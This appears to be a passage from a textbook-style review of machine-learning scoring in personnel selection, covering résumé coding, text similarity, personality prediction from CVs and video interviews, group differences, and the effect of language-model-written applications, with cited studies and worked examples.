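Recurrence is a useful test because a feature can have a plausible label without reflecting anything learned. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic methods could describe many of the features well, but few features recurred. In experiments that Shi and colleagues review, autoencoders with directions frozen at random scored 0.87 on a test of how well descriptions fit, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

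Even a stable, well-named feature can miss cases that fit its name. Shi and colleagues describe one that activated on words beginning with S but not on "short", because a separate feature for "short" activated instead. If a feature for explaining a charge failed to activate whenever an answer mentioned a refund, some applicants would get no credit for their explanations, and the panel would see only examples in which the feature worked. Shi and colleagues also cite comparisons in which classifiers built on autoencoder features did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression. A company that already knows which characteristic it wants to find would usually do better with a probe.

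### What a panel could rate

Asking ten experts to spend 20 seconds on each of 12,288 features would take about 683 hours in total, more than twice as long as reviewing the interview model's original 5,000. Splitting the score into contributions from individual features and a leftover makes a shorter list possible. Suppose the developer trains the autoencoder ten times, keeps the features that recur in nearly every run, and finds 40 that together account for 60% of the variance in hiring scores. Rating these would take the same panel a little over two hours in total. If the panel approved 30 features that account for 45% of the variance, the company would know that 15% comes from features its experts consider irrelevant and 40% from features nobody reviewed or from the leftover. This assumes that the features are roughly uncorrelated, since otherwise their shares would overlap.

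| What the panel receives | Can an agent judge its relevance? | What a favourable rating covers |
|---|---|---|
| A dictionary category or topic | Yes | The listed words, though not every context in which they occur |
| A single embedding dimension | No | Nothing |
| A dimension's top ten texts | Only in appearance | Those ten texts |
| The effect of removing a dimension | No | Nothing, unless another method has named what was removed |
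| A probe with marked examples | Yes | The named characteristic, and the part of the score that follows it |
| Words that moved a score | Yes | The model's behaviour on the sampled answers |
| Recurring autoencoder features | Often | The reviewed features' share of the score |

A company can also use these methods before it builds the score. It could train a probe for each characteristic in its linkage table, using answers that agents have marked, and score applicants only on the probes' outputs. Every input to the score would then have a name and a definition that the panel had approved. The company would still need evidence that each probe measures the characteristic it is named for, such as agreement with a role-play, and the score might predict supervisor ratings less well than one based on all 5,120 numbers.

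## Scoring résumés and application text

Unlike a Facebook post, a résumé is written for employers. The telephone company could score one by coding how closely the applicant's past jobs resemble the agent's job, by training a model to predict recruiters' ratings or later job outcomes, or by measuring how similar the résumé's wording is to the job description. Coding requires a description of the job's requirements first. Training requires one only if the developer uses it to choose the features or the target. Text matching uses the existing job description, even if it was written carelessly.

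Campion and Campion (2023), in *Machine learning applications to personnel selection*, call scoring résumés and application forms the most common current use of machine learning in hiring. They add that the quality of the criterion data limits this scoring, for example when a model learns from recruiters' past screening decisions.

### Coding past jobs against the job's requirements

Sajjadiani, Sojourner and colleagues (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Translate Applicant Work History into Predictors of Performance*, studied 16,071 applications for teaching jobs in Minneapolis from 2007 to 2013. Their software read the description of each past job, assigned it an occupation code and looked up that occupation's O*NET ratings. It then calculated the distance between those ratings (x) and the ratings for the teaching job (y):

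distance = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + …]

A smaller distance means more relevant experience. The researchers also weighted each job by how long the applicant had held it and how long ago they had left. With invented ratings on three requirements, the same method would give these results for the call-centre job:

| Job | Speaking | Serving customers | Arithmetic | Distance from the agent's job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
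| Call-centre agent | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Hotel receptionist | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Crisis counsellor | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Accountant | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3.7 |

The accountant ranks last, as expected. But the counsellor ranks below the receptionist because counselling demands more speaking and service than the agent's job does, and the formula treats a surplus as a mismatch. Someone who knows the agent's job would have to decide which surpluses are harmless. The score also describes only the occupation, so a superb receptionist and a terrible one get the same ratings.

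Sajjadiani and colleagues also sorted applicants' stated reasons for leaving past jobs into escaping a bad job, moving to a better one, leaving involuntarily, and other reasons. They related these variables to four outcomes, including value-added, an estimate of a teacher's effect on students' achievement. The table shows hazard ratios for leaving the district, where a ratio below 1 means a lower risk of leaving.

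| Predictor | Value-added | Expert observation | Student evaluations | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of past jobs | .11 | .05 | −.04 | 0.94 |
| Left to avoid bad jobs | −.11 | −.17 | −.14 | 1.06 |
| Left for better jobs | .09 | .09 | .09 | 0.97 |
| Years of work experience | .02 | −.09 | −.08 | 1.05 |
| *Number of observations* | 866 | 1,728 | 1,342 | 2,225 |

Relevant experience was more strongly related to value-added than years of experience was, as a job analysis would suggest, though the coefficients are small. Outcomes exist only for the people the district hired, so the researchers corrected for selection using the number and quality of the other applicants each person competed against. This correction works only if competition affects who gets hired and is otherwise unrelated to how well they teach.

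In test samples, applicants whom the model recommended for their predicted value-added later scored 0.22 standard deviations higher than the others on that outcome. Expert observers also rated them higher, and they stayed about half a year longer. When Sajjadiani and colleagues used the same résumés to select for predicted retention instead, they got a quite different group of teachers, who stayed 3.5 years longer but whom observers rated 0.13 standard deviations lower.

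The researchers conclude that their method lowers the risk of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group than for another. However, 37% of applicants hadn't reported their race and gender, so the researchers inferred these with a classifier they report to be 95% accurate.

Some work-history items predict an outcome without measuring any skill. The Association for Psychological Science's *In Hiring, Resume Info Could Help Employers Predict Who Will Quit* describes James Breaugh's study of 414 new customer service agents at a telephone company's large call centre. Breaugh tracked whether a current employee had referred them, whether they had applied before and whether they had a job when they applied. The article calls these items an inexpensive and effective way to predict how long people stay. The company could reasonably use them to reduce turnover, but a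 referral doesn't show whether an applicant can calm a customer.

### Training on raters' scores

A large US federal employer that often gets 15,000 or more applicants a year asks each applicant for six *accomplishment records*. Each record is a 200-word account of something the applicant has done that shows a particular competency, such as leadership or critical thinking. Three trained raters read each application and score every competency from 1 to 5. In *Initial Investigation Into Computer Scoring of Candidate Essays for Personnel Selection*, Campion, Campion and colleagues (2016) trained a model to reproduce those scores, using data from 41,429 applicants over six years.

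The software extracted up to 5,000 common terms from each set of answers. A researcher merged synonyms, such as "teamwork" and "working in teams", and the software grouped the results into categories. Each category became a feature, coded 1 if an answer contained it and 0 if not. A regression then weighted these features, other features from job titles, past duties and similar fields, and 154 numerical variables such as test scores and college majors. Each competency had between 1,300 and 1,500 variables.

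Without human help, the model's scores correlated with the raters' scores in the low .40s. Raising the correlation to about .60 took more than 200 hours of a researcher's time, and about 80% of that time went to the final increase from the low .50s. The final average correlation was .64, which fell by about .03 in applications held back for testing. Individual raters' scores correlated at .61 with each other, and Campion and colleagues conclude that the computer was as reliable as one rater.

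That comparison slightly favors the computer, because the computer predicted the sum of three raters' scores, which has a reliability of about .82. One more human rater would correlate at about .71 with that sum (√(.61 × .82)), so the model came close to matching a trained rater but fell slightly short.

Job analysis could inform the competencies, the questions and the raters' scales in this procedure, but it had no direct part in setting the weights. In the leadership model, mentioning "local leaders" slightly raised an applicant's score, while "natural leader" and "official leader" slightly lowered it. An expert might invent a reason for each of these effects, but nobody used such reasoning to set the weights.

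The study's research questions also left out job performance. Campion and colleagues cite an earlier summary of 15 studies, in which human scores of accomplishment records correlated at 0.24 with job performance before corrections. If the model's scores predicted performance only through what they share with the raters' scores, their correlation with performance would be about 0.64 × 0.24 = 0.15.

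### Application text at the Air Force

A later study, *Using Natural Language Processing to Increase Prediction and Reduce Subgroup Differences* (Campion, Campion and colleagues, 2024), did include outcomes after hiring. It covered 1,828 applications to the US Air Force's Officer Training School in 2019, 497 of them for flying jobs. Panels of three colonels had scored every application. The text came from 15 fields, including past duties, achievements, a statement of objectives, letters of reference and an interviewing officer's comments.

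With so few applicants the researchers couldn't estimate a separate weight for each of hundreds of categories. They simply counted the distinct categories in each field, so an applicant got one point for a category however often it appeared. They kept 11 of the 15 text scores, plus college grades and the number of past jobs. The table shows how well the best weighted combination of each set of predictors correlated with the panels' scores:

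| Predictors | Flying jobs | Other jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Mental ability tests | .47 | .20 |
| Tests and text | .55 | .37 |
| Tests, grades and number of jobs | .58 | .39 |
| Tests, grades, number of jobs and text | .62 | .46 |

The colonels had read all this material, so these figures measure how well a formula can reproduce their judgement. Performance in officer training is a more useful criterion. It covered academic tests, leadership exercises, fitness, inspections, and rankings by instructors and peers. Text scores explained 3% to 8% of the variance in training outcomes beyond tests, grades and number of jobs. They also explained 4% to 9% beyond the colonels' scores, so the colonels had apparently overlooked something useful or weighted it badly.

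These increments are adjusted for the number of predictors, but the models still lost accuracy on new cases. The full set of predictors explained 21% of the variance in the composite training score among flying trainees and 19% among the others, but 12% in both groups under cross-validation. The text score with the largest weight for that outcome came from comments written by the interviewing officer rather than the applicant. Leaving those comments out reduced the gains but didn't eliminate them.

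Campion and colleagues also tried merging categories by hand, which made the categories look more sensible but did not improve prediction, so they kept every category that appeared in at least 1% of responses. Two of the researchers then matched each text *field* to characteristics known from research on interviews and biographical questionnaires, and found leadership in 11 of 13 fields. This gives some support for reading a statement of objectives, but it doesn't show that each of the more than 500 categories counted in those statements is relevant to an officer's work.

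Counting categories may also give longer text higher scores. Campion and colleagues argue that people with more experience have more to write about, and when they added word count to their models, it was nonsignificant in nearly all of them. For the non-flying jobs, though, older applicants tended to write more (r = .39).

### What text does to group differences

It seems obvious that adding a predictor with small group differences to one with large differences should shrink the overall gap. It often doesn't. Let d be the gap between two groups' average scores in standard deviations. For the equally weighted sum of two predictors that correlate at r,

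d = (d₁ + d₂) / √(2 + 2r)

If a test has a gap of 1.0 and an uncorrelated text score has a gap of 0.6, their sum has a gap of 1.13, which is larger than the test's alone. Adding the text score reduces the gap only if the text score's own gap is below about 0.4.

In the federal study the gaps on the computer's scores were close to zero, between −.03 and .06. In the Air Force study, the gaps in predicted panel scores for non-flying jobs were:

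| White applicants compared with | Tests | Tests and text | Tests, grades and jobs | Tests, grades, jobs and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | .75 | .44 | .63 | .55 |
| Hispanic applicants | .47 | .32 | .37 | .33 |
| Asian applicants | .50 | .38 | .43 | .39 |

Text helped most when the alternative was a test alone. For flying jobs, adding text to the tests did not significantly reduce any of the gaps, and the gap for Asian applicants rose from .33 to .39. Those samples included only 26 Asian and 21 Black applicants, so these results are weak evidence.

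A smaller average gap doesn't guarantee more equal selection either. Suppose the Air Force had filled its non-flying places from the top quarter of predicted scores. Using tests alone, Black applicants would have passed at 28% of the White rate, and adding text would have raised this to 51%. If the formula already included grades and number of jobs, adding text would have raised the figure only from 37% to 38%. With three quarters of applicants passing, it would have fallen from 71% to 65%.

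### Matching a résumé to a job description

An employer with no past ratings or outcomes can still compare each résumé with the job description. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))

Suppose the telephone company counts only the words "billing", "refunds" and "complaints", and its advert uses them two, one and one times. Four applicants get these scores:

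| Text in the résumé | Word counts | Similarity to the advert |
|---|---|---|
| "Handled billing, refunds and complaints" | (1, 1, 1) | .94 |
| "No experience of billing, refunds or complaints, but keen to learn" | (1, 1, 1) | .94 |
| "Eight years resolving complaints about phone charges" | (0, 0, 1) | .41 |
| The advert itself, pasted in | (2, 1, 1) | 1.00 |

For the first row, the calculation is (2 + 1 + 1) / (√6 × √3) = 0.94. The applicant who copied the advert ranks first, and the applicant with eight years of experience ranks last.

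Embeddings would fix part of this, because an encoder places "phone charges" near "billing". They may still put the inexperienced applicant close to the advert, since both texts are about the same subject and a person can discuss refunds without being good at deciding them. Reviewing the embeddings one dimension at a time wouldn't help, because single dimensions have no clear meaning. Cosine similarity also ignores vector length, so with word counts, a résumé that mentions each duty ten times scores the same as one that mentions each duty once.

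The company could improve the comparison by looking for a passage that matches each task in its job analysis, instead of comparing the text with the advert. A recruiter could then see that an applicant describes explaining charges but nothing like handling a cancellation. This would make the score easier to review, but it would still rely on what applicants say they did and wouldn't measure how well they did it.

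Similarity scores can also depend on details that should make no difference. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested embedding models on more than 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions, varying the names on the résumés. The models significantly favoured names associated with White people in 85.1% of the tests and names associated with women in only 11.1%. Résumé length and how common the name was also affected the results. An employer should delete names before scoring, although, as with Facebook profiles, other details can still reveal race and gender.

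### Personality from a résumé

Some vendors use résumés to estimate personality. The best evidence that this works at all comes from *Machine learning in recruiting* (Grunenberg, Peters and colleagues, 2024), which used data on 8,313 applicants to an Australian platform that places students in part-time jobs. The applicants uploaded CVs averaging 561 words, wrote a short answer about something they wanted to learn, and completed a 20-item personality questionnaire. The researchers extracted 694 features from each kind of text, including word frequencies, topics, LIWC categories and embeddings, and trained models to predict the questionnaire scores.

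Averaged over five traits, the predictions correlated with the questionnaire at .24 from CVs, .18 from short answers and .25 from both. The correlation was highest for extraversion, at .33. A model given only the applicant's gender reached .06, and in earlier studies that Grunenberg and colleagues cite, people judging similar material averaged at best .08. The model clearly detects information that people miss. But a correlation of .25 accounts for about 6% of the variance, and Grunenberg and colleagues advise against using such predictions to make final decisions.

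The predicted traits also correlated more strongly with applicants' stated career interests than the questionnaire scores did (.14 versus .05 on average). Grunenberg and colleagues suggest that the predictions may contain less noise or reflect more work-related differences. Another possibility is that the predictions pick up the subject matter of the CV. An accounting student's CV mentions accounting often, so a score derived from it will correlate with an interest in accounting whether or not it measures personality. The study had no job performance data, which could have helped decide between these explanations.

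Commercial tools have a more basic problem. For *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) bought access to two of them, Humantic AI and Crystal, and submitted material from 94 graduate students in technical subjects. Both tools score dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness (Humantic AI renames the last one), and Humantic AI also scores the Big Five traits. The researchers changed one thing at a time, as far as they could, and correlated the scores before and after. They required a correlation of at least .90, a common minimum for tests used to make decisions about individuals.

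| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | .82 to .92 | .98 to 1.00 |
| A LinkedIn link added to the résumé | Not tested | .08 to .69 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of résumé | .23 to .53 | .18 to .71 |
| Same résumé, a month later | Identical | .96 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months later | .53 to .87 | .23 to .77 |

For Crystal, the format changed from PDF to plain text. Two students scored about 30 for steadiness with plain text and about 60 with a PDF, while two others scored higher with plain text. No job analysis could justify that difference. The drop over several months is easier to excuse because people update their profiles. Both tools let employers rank applicants against each other using either a résumé or a LinkedIn profile, so the gap between those two sources is harder to excuse.

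Humantic AI's figures for that comparison are probably too high. When a résumé contained a LinkedIn link, the tool appeared to take its information from LinkedIn. Among the 27 students whose résumés didn't mention LinkedIn, the correlations ranged from −.31 to .30. The tool also stored links between email addresses and profiles. Once it had stored a link, Rhea and colleagues could change a LinkedIn profile's score by submitting a résumé that contained the words "sneaky" and "adversarial".

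The audit ran from November 2020 to September 2021, so both products may have changed since then. It tested only consistency, so a tool could pass every test in the table without measuring anything relevant to the job. However, a tool that fails can't support decisions about individual applicants.

### When a language model writes the application

The Air Force applications date from 2019, and the federal employer's are older. Those applicants had to write their own statements or find a person to help. A language model can now write a letter for each vacancy in seconds, which changes what an employer can infer about an applicant from a good letter.

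Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how closely applications on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs, were tailored to the job posting. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored applications before language models became available, but not afterwards. They then built an economic model of the market and used it to simulate hiring if written applications carried no information about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Those two percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but the fall in the value of tailoring comes directly from the data.

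Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found a similar pattern when Freelancer.com introduced a tool that drafts cover letters. Workers with access sent letters that matched the job posts more closely, and more of them heard back from employers. But the correlation between a close match and a reply fell by 51%, and employers relied more on workers' past jobs.

This can quickly undermine a score. Suppose that tailoring correlates at 0.3 with skill among people who write their own letters. The telephone company invites the top fifth on tailoring, who average 0.42 standard deviations above the mean in skill. Now suppose half the applicants, who are as skilled on average as the rest, use a language model that gives every letter a tailoring score 1.5 standard deviations above the old average. Only 7% of the people who write their own letters score higher, so about five in six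 of those invited will have used the model. The average skill of those invited falls to about 0.10 standard deviations above the mean.

Help with writing doesn't always have this effect. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, report an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers on an online platform, some of whom got automated suggestions for improving their résumés. Those who got help were 8% more likely to find work, and the researchers found no sign that employers were less satisfied with them. They argue that clear writing helps employers see ability that jobseekers already have. Unlike grammar correction, a model that drafts a whole letter can also supply its content.

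Similarity to the advert is the easiest of the scores in this section to inflate, because a language model can work the advert's phrases into any résumé. A count of distinct categories, as used in the Air Force study, is also vulnerable, since a model can easily add plausible categories. Coded work history is harder to inflate because employers can check job titles and dates, although an applicant could still reword past duties so that the software assigns a more relevant occupation. Accomplishment records often ask for the name of someone who can confirm the story, but employers don't always contact that person.

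## Scoring recorded interviews and open answers

An employer that no longer trusts written applications can ask applicants to answer aloud. Researchers call a recorded interview like the telephone company's an *asynchronous video interview*. Applicants may still use someone else's words, and *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (Hickman, Bosch and colleagues, 2021) had to exclude two people who read their answers from a website. But the employer chooses the questions, so a job analysis can shape the interview from the start.

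### From the question to the score

Suppose the telephone company asks an applicant about a time they calmed an angry customer. The applicant replies, "Her bill was wrong. I let her finish, then I explained the charge and credited her account."

A job analysis supports this question well, because calming angry customers is the most important task in the company's linkage table. But a model may score answers to a job-specific question poorly if it was trained on answers to other questions. Koenig and colleagues tested this on 7,017 answers from applicants to more than 50 organisations, all to questions about providing exceptional service. For two of the seven questions, models trained on the other questions had agreement with experts of only .35 and .16. When the training data also included some rated answers to the question being scored, agreement rose to .72 and .61. A company that writes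 a better question therefore needs people to rate some answers to it before relying on the model's scores.

Next, software transcribes the answer. It might mistake "credited her account" for "edited her account", and the transcript would then omit something the job analysis lists as important. Anyone can catch this error by listening to the recording.

The software then extracts features. The word-based features in Hickman and colleagues' study were the length of the answer, the share of long words, 70 LIWC categories, and counts of single words and two-word phrases. Newer systems often use embeddings, whose individual dimensions an expert cannot review.

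The audio features were pitch, loudness, small irregularities in the voice, and the length of stretches with and without speech. The company's definition of patience includes keeping an even tone, so a job analysis seems to support some of these features. But the applicant is describing a past call to a camera, and someone whose voice is steady in that setting may not keep it steady on a call with someone who is shouting.

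They took the position of the head and 19 *action units* from the picture. Action units are movements of particular facial muscles, such as those that raise the corners of the mouth. They avoided software that labels emotions, because people in interviews may feel pressure to look calm. The telephone company's job analysis doesn't support using facial features, since callers can't see the agent. Friendliness towards customers might matter in a shop, but an expert would still struggle to say how much any one muscle should count.

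The trained model combines the features. In this invented example, an average applicant gets 60 points:

| Feature | Applicant's value, in standard deviations from average | Points per standard deviation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words about explaining | 1.5 | 4 | +6 |
| Length of answers | 1.0 | 5 | +5 |
| Length of pauses | 0.5 | −4 | −2 |
| Smiling | 1.0 | 2 | +2 |

The total is 71. The job analysis supports the first row and perhaps part of the second. If a bad connection raises the measured pauses from 0.5 to 2.0, the total falls to 65, even though the applicant said the same things.

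A job analysis can also improve the training target. If people rate past answers on a scale with examples of good and poor customer handling, the model learns to reproduce ratings that are relevant to the job. But the job analysis cannot show that the model's "patience" score measures patience. The company needs convergent and discriminant evidence for that.

### Personality scores

Hickman and colleagues looked for such evidence in personality scores. They collected 1,073 mock interviews from online workers and students in three samples and trained models on two kinds of target: people's own answers to a personality questionnaire, and ratings by trained observers who watched the recordings. The study calls the second kind interviewer reports. The table shows how well the models' scores matched these targets in people whom the researchers had held out of training, averaged over five traits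 and three samples:

| Training target | Correlation with the same trait | Average size of correlation with other traits |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | .12 | .08 |
| Interviewer reports | .40 | .20 |

Interviewer reports are easier for software to reproduce than self-reports because the raters judged the same recordings that the software analysed, whereas self-reports also reflect thoughts, feelings and behaviour outside the interview. The two kinds of report often disagree. For conscientiousness, they correlated at only .09 on average, and models trained on self-reports predicted the trait at .01. This weak result matters because conscientiousness predicts performance in a wider range of jobs than the other traits do. A model trained on interviewer reports estimates how conscientious someone looks on video. That impression may still predict behaviour at work, but an employer would need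 separate evidence that it does.

The models trained on interviewer reports did not always separate the traits well. Participants in the third sample answered questions written to bring out the five traits, yet the models' scores for different traits correlated with each other at about .38, as strongly as with the ratings they were meant to reproduce. The human ratings in that sample were also less reliable than in the first (.60 against .72 on average), so the questions may not be the cause.

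Hickman and colleagues had another 99 students answer the same questions twice, an average of 16 days apart. They describe retest reliability as mixed for the models trained on interviewer reports and found little evidence of it for the others. Some instability is expected in interviews, because people may practise or tell a different story the second time. They cite an earlier study of 2,060 people in which scores from human-scored interviews a year apart correlated at only .26 to .35.

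The models trained on interviewer reports also predicted academic outcomes, but the study did not include job performance. SIOP's *Research Brief of Hickman et al.'s 2022 Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* describes the result as some validity evidence for models trained on observers' reports.

### Competency scores at HireVue

*Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, included data on job outcomes. Most of the researchers worked for HireVue, a large vendor of video interviews with an interest in the results. Trained raters scored real applicants' answers on fifteen competencies, including composure, problem solving and service orientation. The researchers then trained models to predict those scores from the transcripts alone.

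The scores correlated at .66 on average with human ratings of the same competency, and at .72 with scores from a repeat interview. In five organisations, they correlated at .24 on average with job performance, before any corrections. Few other studies of automated interviews have performance data from several employers. If half of all applicants would make satisfactory agents, hiring the top fifth on a predictor with this correlation would raise the success rate from 50% to about 63%, which is a useful gain.

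The evidence that these are fifteen separate competencies is weaker. The average discriminant correlation was .58, not far below .66. Suppose that two competency scores each have a reliability of .72 and correlate with each other at .58. The reliability of the difference between them is

(0.72 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.33

If an applicant scores 75 for composure and 60 for service orientation, the difference between the scores has a reliability of 0.33, so it is a poor basis for a decision. The telephone company would do better to average the relevant scores.

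In HireVue's method, employers use job analysis to pick the competencies that matter for a job. To help with this, fifteen psychologists rated how closely each competency's definition matched descriptors in O*NET. Their averaged ratings had a median reliability of .96, which by the Spearman–Brown formula implies about .62 for a single psychologist. They agreed, for example, that composure is essentially what O*NET calls stress tolerance. These ratings connect the score's label to the language of job analysis, but they don't show whether a transcript can reveal composure. The correlations with human ratings of the interviews address that question only in part, since the raters worked from the same interviews.

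### When the question is a piece of the job

An expert can judge content most confidently when the applicant does something an employee would do. Koenig and colleagues report four assessments of this kind:

| Task | Agreement of model with human ratings | People with job data | Correlation with a job outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a manager's emails | .69 | 157 | .27 and .24 with supervisors' ratings |
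| Writing answers to management problems | .77 | 260 | .07 with supervisors' ratings |
| Speaking to colleagues in five scenarios | .66 to .74 | 290 | .12 with managers' ratings |
| Picking orders, loading cargo and stocking shelves in a simulation | No human ratings | About 36,000 | .09 with productivity |

In the email exercise, people wrote replies as a manager would, for example to coach an employee who was always late. The model's scores for coaching and influence predicted job performance better than the human assessors' scores, which had correlations of .16 and .19 with performance. This can happen because a model applies the same rule to everyone, while assessors differ and get tired. The model's correlation for coaching was .27, with a 95% confidence interval from about .12 to .41 based on 157 people.

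Koenig and colleagues also tried a simpler model that counted words only in sentences containing terms linked to the skill. Its scores agreed less with the assessors' scores (.62 against .69) but predicted job performance almost as well, at .26 and .22. An employer using the simpler model could show those terms to a panel and lose very little predictive accuracy.

The written management problems had fuller content evidence. A consulting firm built the assessment from a job analysis of the manager's role, and experts from the organisation explained what separated good answers from bad ones and confirmed the rating scales. The model reproduced the human ratings well, but none of its correlations with supervisors' ratings was statistically significant. The correlation for the score the employer used was only .07, with a confidence interval from about −.05 to .19. Even that figure may be too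 high, because the employer chose the two competencies in the score partly for their correlations with the same supervisors' ratings. The researchers had no job performance correlations for the human ratings, so they couldn't tell whether the low correlations were due to the model or to what the raters looked for.

For the spoken scenarios, 40 psychologists scored employees of a large technology company on seven KSAOs, such as active listening and decision making. Koenig and colleagues report reliabilities of .91 to .94 for the averaged ratings. The Spearman–Brown formula gives those figures for 40 raters, but at most six scored any one person, and for six it gives .61 to .71. The ratings the model had to predict were therefore much noisier than the reported reliabilities imply, which makes its agreement with them (.66 to .74) more impressive. The model's overall score predicted job performance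 about as well as the human score did (.12 against .13). These employees had already passed a demanding selection process, and correcting for that and for unreliable performance ratings raises the model's figure to .23.

The warehouse simulation used questions about work history and logs of people's actions instead of open answers. Its tasks closely copied the job, and the outcomes were objective records, but models still predicted who would leave within a month no better than chance, and the best model of productivity reached only .17. The employer cared most about turnover, so it chose a weighted score that correlated at −.08 with leaving and .09 with productivity, compared with −.02 and .08 for its old scoring. Between 50% and 70% of the outcome data were missing, which may partly explain the weak results. Another possible explanation is that a short simulation shows whether people can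 do the work, while productivity over three months depends more on whether they keep at it.

A close match between task and job does not ensure that a score predicts well or reflects the skill named in the job analysis. In the email exercise, automated scores for two exercises meant to measure the same skill correlated at .33, nearly the same as the .31 for exercises meant to measure different skills. The assessors' scores did not distinguish the skills either, so the models could not learn the distinction from them.

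Scores may also depend too much on length. Long replies may cover more of what an exercise asks for, as Koenig and colleagues argue, but scores from the main email model correlated more strongly with reply length (.74) than assessors' scores did (.50). In the spoken scenarios, the number of words people used had no relation to their job performance (−.01). An employer should check whether a score still predicts anything among answers of similar length.

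### Why HireVue stopped scoring faces

In November 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate HireVue. It argued that the company's scoring of faces and voices was unproven and hidden from applicants, and might discriminate. In January 2021, HireVue announced that it had removed visual features from its assessments. It explained that language analysis had improved so much that visual features no longer added enough to prediction.

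Liff and colleagues give further reasons for using only text. Earlier research had found larger group differences when models included nonverbal behaviour, and some models that use facial images work less well on people with darker skin. Applicants may also react badly if they learn that software is judging their expressions. None of these reasons concerns content relevance, although a job analysis for telephone work would have ruled out facial features before anyone collected data.

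A dataset published in 2026 allows a comparison of words, voice and face. For Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *AVI-Personality*, 646 people recorded answers to six questions, and trained raters scored their personality. The researchers then tested 27 models on 130 people held out of training. The measure is mean squared error, the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings on a five-point scale, so lower is better:

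| Input | Error of the best model | Approximate share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Words | .125 | 42% |
| Voice | .190 | 11% |
| Face and other visual information | .161 | 25% |
| Combination | .123 | 43% |

The shares in the last column are rough calculations that compare each model's error with .214. That was the average error of two visual models, which had identical errors on every trait, as they would if both gave everyone an average rating. By this measure, adding voice and face to words gained about one percentage point, which is far too little to distinguish from chance with 130 people.

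*Are Automated Video Interviews Smart Enough?* (Hickman, Tay and Woo, 2025) examined the same issue for cognitive ability. A later paper on the AVI Challenge, a research competition, cites it as a sign that words are more informative about ability than voice or facial behaviour.

The visual models could have reached their 25% by learning how faces influence raters, since the raters watched the videos. That would justify using facial features only if the raters' reactions to faces were relevant to the job. To find out, a researcher would have to correlate scores from words, voice and face separately with job performance. HireVue's statement describes such a comparison, but Liff and colleagues tested only text.

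### Accents, disabilities and bad recordings

Even without sound features, the score depends on the speaker's voice, because the voice affects the transcript. For the spoken scenarios, Koenig and colleagues measured the transcripts' *word error rate*, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. It was .11 for American accents, .18 for Indian accents and .21 for Chinese accents.

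Asian employees who had spent most of their lives in countries where English is not the main language scored 0.56 standard deviations below White employees in the human ratings and 0.68 below in the model's. For Asian employees from English-speaking countries, the gap was 0.20 in both. Most of the model's gap for the first group was thus already present in the human ratings. Transcription errors are a plausible cause of the rest, although the study did not isolate their effect. Koenig and colleagues found no significant evidence that the scores predicted performance differently across groups.

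A disability can affect almost any of the features. A stammer lengthens silences and reduces the number of voiced segments per second, and Hickman and colleagues' list of sound features includes both measures. Partial facial paralysis lowers the readings for several action units, and a blind applicant may not face the camera. A text-only model does not use these measurements, but a stammer can still cause repeated words or transcription errors, and a deaf applicant who signs produces no spoken transcript.

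A job analysis helps here because it separates what the work requires from what the software measures. Callers must be able to understand an agent, and many people who stammer are easy to understand. No task on the company's list requires a certain number of voiced segments per second.

Poor recordings are also common. Hickman and colleagues lost 35 of 467 interviews in one sample and 44 of 361 in another to technical problems. Researchers can leave these people out, but an employer that did so would be rejecting them for a faulty microphone. In the study by Koenig and colleagues, between 1.5% and 3% of recordings had severe sound problems, and the transcription software's confidence ratings helped to identify them. The telephone company could check these ratings before scoring and let applicants record unclear answers again.

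### The AVI Challenge

Much of the newest work on automated interviews uses shared datasets, which let research teams compare models on the same recordings. In one of these, AVI-Personality, participants applied for a fictitious management traineeship, so the data contain no job outcomes. Models can instead be trained to predict personality questionnaire scores, trained raters' judgements of personality, recruiters' ratings or cognitive ability test scores. *EMMR* (2026), a model that combines words, voice and face, also predicts personality. It had the lowest error for conscientiousness in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues.

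The recruiters' ratings come closest to a hiring decision, but they are an unreliable target. At least two recruiters rated each person on integrity, collegiality, social versatility, development orientation and overall suitability. The reliability of these ratings, counting differences in strictness as error, ranged from .32 to .46. The four competencies together explained 87% of the variance in overall suitability, which Zhang and colleagues take as support for the ratings. It could equally mean that each recruiter based all five ratings on one general impression, especially as the ratings reflected a single underlying component.

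The AVI Challenge 2026 used very similar data from 644 people and set two tasks, predicting self-reported personality and sorting people into low, medium and high cognitive ability. *Frozen Multimodal Embeddings for AI-Assisted Interview Assessment of Personality and Cognitive Ability* (Hung, Suen and colleagues, 2026) describes one team's entry. The team left existing image, sound and text encoders unchanged, or "frozen", and trained only small models on the resulting embeddings, because 450 training examples are too few to adjust a large network safely.

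On personality, this reduced the average squared error from .333 for the organisers' model to .270, but the team had tuned its system on the same 64 people it used to calculate that figure. In a stricter check on rotating parts of the data, without that tuning, the error was .343. The two checks used different people, so their errors are not directly comparable, but the improvement may be much smaller than it looks.

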